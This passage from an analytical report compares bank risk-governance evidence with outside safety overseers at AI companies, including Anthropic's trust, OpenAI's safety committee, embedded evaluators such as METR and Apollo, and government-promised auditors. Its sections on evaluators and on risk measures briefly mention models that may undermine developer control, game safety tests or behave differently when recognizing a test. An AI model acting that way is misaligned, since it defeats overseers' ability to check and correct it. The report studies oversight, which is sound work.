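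Supervisors could look for such cases more easily than academics can, because they already have access to committees' minutes. They could pick banks at random, list the occasions when a committee questioned a risk, and check what managers did next. If managers cut a position, supervisors would still have to judge whether it would have caused a loss, and whether managers would have cut it without the committee's questions.

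## Outside safety overseers at AI companies and what they can see and decide

Outside safety overseers are people or bodies that are not part of a company's management and whose job is to check its safety decisions. At the leading AI companies, the overseers with formal power over those decisions learn most of what they know from managers. Others can inspect the models directly but have no power to stop anything. Most of these arrangements are new, and only a few have faced a documented test.

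### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against profit. In 2023 it described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a shareholder whose special class of shares lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. The number it can elect rises in stages to a majority of the board.

Anthropic chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms, elect their successors and may not have a financial stake in the company. The trust has the same legal purpose as Anthropic, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so the trustees do not represent the other shareholders.

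The trust has little direct say over particular decisions and can't order Anthropic to stop training a model or to withhold one. It can elect directors who might do so and replace directors who refuse, but this power, though strong, is slow to take effect. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of certain actions that could significantly change the business, and its safety policy has provided for sharing some decisions about dangerous capabilities with them. This information comes from management, and the trust has no publicly known staff to check it.

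A large enough majority of shareholders can change the powers of Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and it is a reasonable precaution for an untested arrangement. But it means the trust keeps its powers only while enough shareholders accept them, and the 2023 description did not specify how large the majority must be.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

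Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version, which dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors kept going. Instead, the company promised to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports, some of which would be reviewed by outsiders. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought the company was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

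Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping the company's training while competitors continued would not help anyone. Anthropic's announcement gave three further reasons: tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and the strictest security measures might be impossible for any single company to implement.

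These arguments are serious, because if one careful company pauses, a less careful one could take the lead. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had reviewed an early draft. He told TIME that the change was more evidence that society was not prepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

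Anthropic had to consult the trust before giving up its best-known safety commitment, but it did not need the trust's consent. Under the version of the policy then in force, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. By then the trust had chosen at least two of the directors, the software executive Jay Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Neither the trustees' advice nor any objection from them appears to be public.

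### The OpenAI board that dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI had given its outside directors much more direct power. A nonprofit board controlled the company and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. On November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were the outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They said in a statement that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, which made it harder for the board to do its job.

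The directors gave no examples, so employees and investors had little reason to side with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that:

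- the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter;
- Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies;
- he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on several occasions, so directors could not tell how well those processes were working.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI has also said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

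Taylor and Summers relied mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That finding does not fully resolve Toner's third claim, since directors could be misinformed about safety processes without having a particular safety concern. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot see whether the lawyers examined the claim.

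Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people involved, and he acknowledged relying on secondhand knowledge. The directors' case against Altman therefore depended heavily on what two other executives had chosen to give them.

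### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation also kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had investigated the plan and agreed, on certain terms, not to oppose it.

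The most important terms for safety, as Delaware's attorney general set them out, were these:

- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
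- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the corporation's. The chair may attend the corporation's board meetings and receives all the information its directors receive.
- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the corporation's board.

The last term was needed because the two boards were almost the same. At the time of the reorganization, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, was also a director of the corporation. Altman sat on both boards. The foundation also owns shares in OpenAI, which give it a large financial interest in the company's success. Anthropic's trustees are more independent in this respect, but OpenAI's committee has the more immediate power.

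The committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024, when Altman was one of its members. He left that September, and the committee gained the power to delay releases. The terms are less clear about whether it could also halt a model's training or its use inside the company. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. An overseer may influence managers without ever using its power in public, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

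The committee sees the same papers that managers prepare for the corporation's directors. At least one group of outside evaluators will now also give it their complete findings.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

None of the other three large American AI developers has a publicly known body comparable to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes. The safety councils DeepMind has described consist of its own managers and staff. DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure for years, but the talks ended in 2021 without a deal, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

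Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. The company funds an Oversight Board with outside members, which reviews content on Meta's platforms. The board's rulings on whether to remove individual posts are binding, but it has no authority over whether Meta trains or releases an AI model.

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Elon Musk controls the combined company. CNBC reported that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

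All three companies have independent directors, who could ask about AI safety as they could about any other risk. But at each company, one or two people can outvote the other shareholders.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside a company and examine its models and practices. Apollo Research, a British group that tests whether models deceive their developers, argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators have usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a company may use a model internally long before then, and the danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model. Testing finished models could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

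In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The following month, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

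METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, without revealing what was removed.

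These terms are much better for METR than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report under terms that let the company veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. However, they had seen only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

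Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new firms. Those firms include Accenture, whose AI arm became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September.

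Before Anthropic announced the October terms, the blogger SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. Gyges pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also worked in a research center that hosted some of those employees. Gyges further objected that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

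The October terms address only part of this. Anthropic's criteria for independence bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate, but friendships are harder to rule out in a small field. METR also has no legal right to be inside the company, although Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR can't order the company to change anything, so its influence depends on what it publishes and whether managers, directors or governments act on it.

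### What METR found and what readers could check

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether Claude could automate research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, but judged that the report did not adequately support it.

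The next disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its public August report, the company wrote that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

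In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement only because it had seen material that other outsiders could not see.

That review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For the assessment, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29. Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records and employees' explanations.

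Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is quite uncertain. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9, but other plausible assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers could check little of this, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and to describe where the redactions mattered. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern, particularly for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, but it means the public now has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

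This assessment only partly tests the new arrangement. The work began two months before the October announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the much narrower categories it later described. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower terms leave more of the evidence unredacted.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI used to keep more control over what evaluators published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its contracts required written approval in advance and treated results from unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential.

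In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would have access like that of employees. Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organizations. Each has its own task and its own terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months, who are examining whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether anyone would notice.
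- **METR** is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior over six weeks, starting in early December.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

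Goodfire is the least like an overseer, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Transluce has described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It writes that it takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

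Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because those may be the company's most capable models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can bring it disputes about access or redactions. This gives the committee information that managers have not edited, though managers still decide what Transluce can examine.

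Under its terms, Apollo can publish something an employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits on publication "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

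Critics objected mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about management would probably hesitate to use this channel.

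OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the pilot does not fulfill Altman's promise. The pilot still gives outsiders more than the 2025 contracts did, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

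### The auditors due by December 31

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to several after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the meeting, and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* lists the deadlines.

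By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies choose their own auditors. The published commitments do not set a date for finishing an audit or specify what the auditors must be able to see, whether they may publish their findings, or what happens if a company fails. The auditors are also due to be in place a month before the internal standards that they would presumably check.

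The deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic linked its evaluators to the accord in October, and OpenAI presented its four assessors as part of meeting its commitments. The promise could matter more at Google, Meta and SpaceX, where no outside body has had a comparable role, and at Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. If the board committee does more than meet once, it could also be important there.

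Auditors will also have to work without agreed methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra warns that people are talking about "auditing" AI safety before the science can support it. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because its training taught it to game such tests. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. An auditor can still check whether a company followed its own procedures, but that is a much narrower question than whether its models are safe.

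### The overseers' powers compared

The table leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which have only their ordinary boards until their auditors start work.

| Body | Who chooses and can remove it | Whom it serves | What it sees without managers' help | What it can stop | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect their successors; a large shareholder majority can change its powers | The company's public purpose | Little that is publicly known | Nothing directly; it elects directors | No regular public reports |
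| OpenAI Foundation's board | Its own directors | The nonprofit's mission | Little, though its safety committee hears from assessors | It can replace the corporation's directors | Its own decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The nonprofit's mission | Transluce's unredacted findings | The release of a model | Its proceedings are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invites it and can end the arrangement | The public, through its reports | Internal tools, records and staff | Nothing | Its own reports, with redactions in set categories |
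| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI chooses them and sets their access | Mostly the public; for Goodfire, mainly OpenAI's researchers | Selected models, data and tests | Nothing | Their own reports, with redactions |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company hires its own | Not specified | Not specified | Nothing specified | Not specified |

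## What the bank evidence predicts for AI safety overseers

Large American banks have worked under the risk committee rule since 2015. Most of the bodies that oversee safety at AI companies are less than four years old and have little track record, so the bank evidence is one of the few guides to how well they will work. That evidence supports eight predictions, some much more strongly than others. AI companies differ from banks in ways that strengthen some of these predictions and weaken others.

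### Requiring a safety committee will not lower risk by itself

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. They think this would address the problems that led OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to adopt unusual structures full of conflicts of interest.

Congress tried something similar with banks when the Dodd-Frank Act required some of them to have a board risk committee. Risk fell after the Act, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that it fell no more at banks that had to add a committee than at banks that already had one. This is fairly good evidence that the committees did not have a large effect on risk, but it does not rule out a small effect or a benefit in a crisis.

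The best objection is that AI companies are starting with weaker risk governance than banks had. Most large banks already had a risk committee in 2010, and all of them had supervisors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies on risk governance, and the median was 20%. Only G42, based in Abu Dhabi, had a formal risk committee. None had a central team coordinating all its AI risk management, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The banks without a committee were also mostly simpler and had less use for one, which is hardly true of companies building the most capable AI models. Legally requiring a risk committee might therefore achieve more at AI companies than it did at banks, if the committee can get information and act on it.

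### Whom overseers serve matters more than their independence from managers

A director who is independent of the managers but loyal to the shareholders may approve a risk that enriches shareholders at other people's expense. This prediction rests mainly on theory, because bank statistics give it little support. Minton and colleagues found lower share-price risk at banks with more independent directors, and Erkens and colleagues found no link between independence and risk before the crisis. During the crisis, independent boards raised capital at their shareholders' expense. Bank directors may have been more careful than their legal duty to shareholders required.

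At OpenAI and Anthropic, the overseers with formal power serve a public mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. They limited the influence of ordinary shareholders but gave valuable stakes to "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees and the technology companies that supply computing power. These groups can do more than vote or sell their shares, because engineers can leave together and a cloud provider can cut off the servers.

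OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to oppose Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. Investors began withdrawing from deals to buy employees' shares, and a sale completed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. A board with a public mission must therefore also withstand pressure from people whose wealth depends on the company's growth. The chapter considers tying employees' share awards to safety goals, but notes that safety is hard to measure and that some harms would appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out.

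Mission overseers also need enough votes. In October 2026 a LessWrong user, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that Anthropic's trust could elect four of the company's seven directors but that one of the four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. When Anthropic went public in November, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

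### Overseers who rely on managers' summaries will learn of trouble late

Wells Fargo's directors learned the most about its sales scandal from a newspaper, a lawsuit and a public settlement. Reporters were writing about JPMorgan's trades before its risk committee understood them. These cases are good evidence of how managers' summaries fail, but they are not good evidence of how often this happens.

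OpenAI may already be an example. Helen Toner said that its board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Fortune (2026) reported that former directors testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that Altman had misled them. OpenAI's later directors have disputed Toner's account. The jury ruled against Musk, but the verdict does not settle the directors' complaint because the jury was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk.

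Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recommends a remedy that banks use. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), he applies a common model of risk management to AI companies:

1. The people who develop and sell the product are responsible for its risks.
2. Risk and compliance staff advise them and challenge their decisions.
3. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board, independently of management.

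Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that part-time directors need an independent ally of this kind inside the company. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer (CRO) tells the board how large the risks are, while the chief auditor tells it how far to trust the CRO's methods. An AI company's auditors might find that nobody had tested a model for some dangerous ability, or that the people who built a model were also interpreting its test results. They could also take complaints from employees afraid to go to their managers.

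Wells Fargo's internal auditors, however, rated the bank's process for detecting sales violations "effective." Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture an audit team and that few people know both AI and auditing. He also calls the case for the three lines model theoretical, because robust evidence on it is lacking. He recommends using outside auditors as well. Banks' experience suggests that an internal auditor at an AI company would help mainly by running tests and interviewing staff, since a review of documents might only repeat what managers had written.

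The main objection to this prediction is that some AI overseers depend less on summaries than bank directors did. METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools and talk to employees. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. This right is broad, but Wells Fargo's directors could also have requested the total number of dismissals, and trustees can use the right only if they know what to ask for.

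### Access without power will rarely change costly decisions

For four years, Federal Reserve supervisors sent Wells Fargo critical letters without getting the changes they wanted. The bank did much more after the Federal Reserve capped its growth. Supervisors also told Silicon Valley Bank's directors in person that the bank's governance was deficient, but the bank still failed. These cases suggest that an overseer with access but no power to compel changes will not affect decisions. But the evidence comes from only two banks, and much else changed at Wells Fargo while the cap was in force.

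The prediction is probably too strong in that form. Bank risk committees settle many questions with managers informally, and an evaluator that can publish its findings can embarrass a company. More plausibly, an overseer without power can get managers to make inexpensive fixes but cannot make them delay an important product.

Formal power over releases is also not entirely clear. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the foundation's safety committee can intervene. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

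Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that giving overseers more power carries its own risk. They study "self-appointed mission guardians," who can override investors to protect a company's mission and who choose their own successors. They identify such guardians at only three companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and let the licensee keep selling the ice cream permanently. The announcement had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what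 the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the firing of Altman as a similar failure, because it nearly destroyed OpenAI and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left. They think Anthropic is less likely to have such a crisis, because a large enough majority of its stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to discourage the trustees from going too far.

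Two failures are not much evidence, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been safer if its board had never acted. The law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal also concluded that safety concerns had not caused it. But the kill switch does involve a trade-off, because trustees whom investors can remove have a reason to avoid decisions that would cost investors a lot, and outside overseers matter most for those decisions. The Federal Reserve did not face this pressure when it capped Wells Fargo's growth, since neither the bank's shareholders nor its employees could dismiss it. A regulator outside the company may therefore be better placed than a trust or a board to make such decisions.

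### Companies will loosen their own limits when the limits start to bind

When JPMorgan's investment office exceeded its risk limit, the bank temporarily raised its firm-wide limit and then adopted a model that halved the measured risk. SVB changed its assumptions about depositors, which reduced its measured interest-rate risk. These cases predict that AI companies will also loosen their limits or change how they measure risk unless someone outside management has to consent.

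The two banks show clearly how this happens, but again not how often. The evidence on requiring outside consent is weaker still. Nobody outside these banks had to approve the changes, so we can only guess that an outsider would have refused.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause, which did not need the trust's consent, fits the prediction well.

Loosening a limit can still be the right decision, because a new risk model may be more accurate, or a pause by one company may help a less careful rival. Requiring outside consent could also backfire, since a company that cannot loosen its limits alone has a reason to make them vague or generous from the start. Letting an outsider approve temporary exceptions might reduce that problem, although exceptions can also go wrong, as JPMorgan's temporary increase did.

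### A safety head should report to the overseers, though the evidence is thin

Aebi and colleagues found far better returns during the crisis at banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. But only 13 banks had either arrangement, so the prediction about reporting lines is the most weakly supported of the eight. Ellul and Yerramilli have better evidence that banks with influential CROs tend to have lower risk, but they measured the CRO's pay and rank, not the reporting line.

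The Wells Fargo case provides some support for a direct reporting line, since the risk officer for the bank's retail arm reported to the executive whose sales goals had caused the misconduct. But the best objection comes from the same case. The bank's CRO, on whom the risk committee relied, knew roughly how many people the bank had dismissed and apparently did not tell the committee. A direct line lets a safety head pass on bad news but does not ensure that they will. Who can dismiss the safety head and who sets their pay probably matter more. Colleagues may also confide less in someone they regard as the overseers' informant.

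Few AI companies have anyone in a comparable role. In the 2025 scores of 12 companies, only Anthropic got most of the available credit for having a dedicated risk officer, its responsible scaling officer. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear whether this officer makes decisions about risk or challenges other people's decisions. This matters because someone who approves a safety decision cannot report on it independently.

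### Required paperwork will crowd out inquiry

Chairs of bank risk committees estimated that regulation took up about half of their meetings, and the Federal Reserve accepted that its own guidance had distracted boards from their main job. However, no study cited here shows that committees asked better questions once they had less paperwork, or that their banks then became safer.

AI companies face a growing number of reporting duties. Many leading developers have signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the code requires them to assign responsibility for checking how well they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The auditors that six companies promised the White House will presumably produce more reports.

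Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue," in which a board receives separate reports from many reviewers and can still miss important gaps. He suggests that reviewers coordinate and, where appropriate, write integrated reports. That would save the overseers time, but if the reviewers agree on one account beforehand, the overseers may never learn that the reviewers had disagreed.

At present, having too few reports may be a bigger problem at AI companies than having too many. METR was able to criticize Anthropic's reasoning about the risks of automated research because the company had put that reasoning in a Risk Report. Required documents are useful if they contain claims that someone can check, but are more likely to crowd out inquiry if they mainly describe procedures.

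### Experts can support more risk as well as less

Minton and colleagues found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found that among 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009, those with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards also took more risk, without performing better. Froneberg and colleagues suggest that overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards were responsible. Stock market pressure cannot easily explain the German result, because cooperative banks belong to their members and have no stock price.

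Fernandes and Fich (2009) reached the opposite conclusion in a study of 398 American banks. Banks whose outside directors had more financial experience had better stock returns during the crisis, were less likely to fail and received smaller bailouts. Gilani and colleagues also found that banks with more financial experts aimed for higher capital. The evidence shows that expertise does not always reduce risk, but it does not establish that expertise usually increases it.

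The kind of expertise probably matters. Someone who has spent years building AI models may recognize a dangerous result sooner than a retired executive would, but may also be more confident that engineers can fix it. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board. He also attends the corporation's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. His background is closer to a risk officer's than a trader's, but the bank studies do not separate directors with these two backgrounds.

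The strongest objection is that overseers without expertise are worse. JPMorgan's risk committee had no member with recent experience in finance, and AI overseers who do not understand a model's test results cannot tell whether managers have described them fairly. This is a reason to appoint several experts with different backgrounds rather than none.

### Observations that would test the predictions

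| Prediction | Would support it | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requiring a body does not lower risk by itself | Companies hire auditors but keep the same safeguards and release plans | Companies add safeguards or delay releases soon after a new body starts work |
| Loyalties matter more than independence | Overseers with a public mission oppose risks that ordinary independent directors accept | Both groups make similar decisions about similar risks |
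| Overseers learn of trouble late | They first hear of serious incidents from reporters, regulators or leaks | Dated records show that they usually hear from managers or their own staff first |
| Access without power rarely changes costly decisions | Managers fix an evaluator's minor findings but release the model on schedule | Managers delay an important model because of an evaluator's advice alone |
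| Companies loosen limits that bind | Limits that a company can change alone weaken just before a model would exceed them, while limits that need outside consent last | Both kinds of limit last equally long |
| The safety head's reporting line matters | Bad news reaches overseers sooner where the safety head reports to them | It arrives equally fast where the safety head reports to the chief executive |
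| Paperwork crowds out inquiry | Overseers make fewer requests of their own as required reports multiply | The reports prompt them to ask more questions |
| Experts can support more risk | Some expert overseers approve risks that other overseers oppose | Experts are consistently the more cautious members |

Comparing two sets of rules at OpenAI could help test the prediction about limits. OpenAI sets its own risk thresholds, but it agreed to other safety terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and presumably can't change those alone. If the thresholds weaken over the next few years and the agreed terms do not, requiring outside consent for changes will look more valuable. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because the two sets of rules cover different things.

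Statistics will not help much with any of these tests, because only six companies made the White House commitments, and even the bank study with 14 affected banks could have missed a moderate effect. Detailed records would be more useful, but Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well OpenAI is governed because it does not have to make much public. A regulator that could read minutes in confidence would be better able to carry out most of these tests.

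### AI companies lack agreed risk measures and loss records

A bank can estimate value-at-risk from years of market prices and check the estimate against its daily losses. Schuett points out that many risks from advanced AI have no precedent, so developers often have to rely on forecasts. Tests of a model may also mislead if the model recognizes them and behaves differently.

A few years without a disaster would not settle the matter. Suppose six companies operate for five years without causing a catastrophe. If each has the same constant risk *p* per year, and the risks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is:

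(1 − *p*)³⁰

This probability is still 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so the record would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any annual risk up to that figure.

The lack of risk measures strengthens the prediction that companies will loosen their own limits, because critics will find it hard to prove that a company has exceeded one. Anthropic cited the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold as one reason for changing its policy. The lack of measures also makes overseers rely more on judgment, so their expertise matters more, whether its effect is good or bad.

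Its effect on the prediction about managers' summaries is mixed. Wells Fargo's managers knew the figure they left out, but an AI company's managers may not know how dangerous a model is. Overseers would then still learn of trouble late, but only better tests, not more candid managers, would solve the problem.

### AI companies make decisions between board meetings

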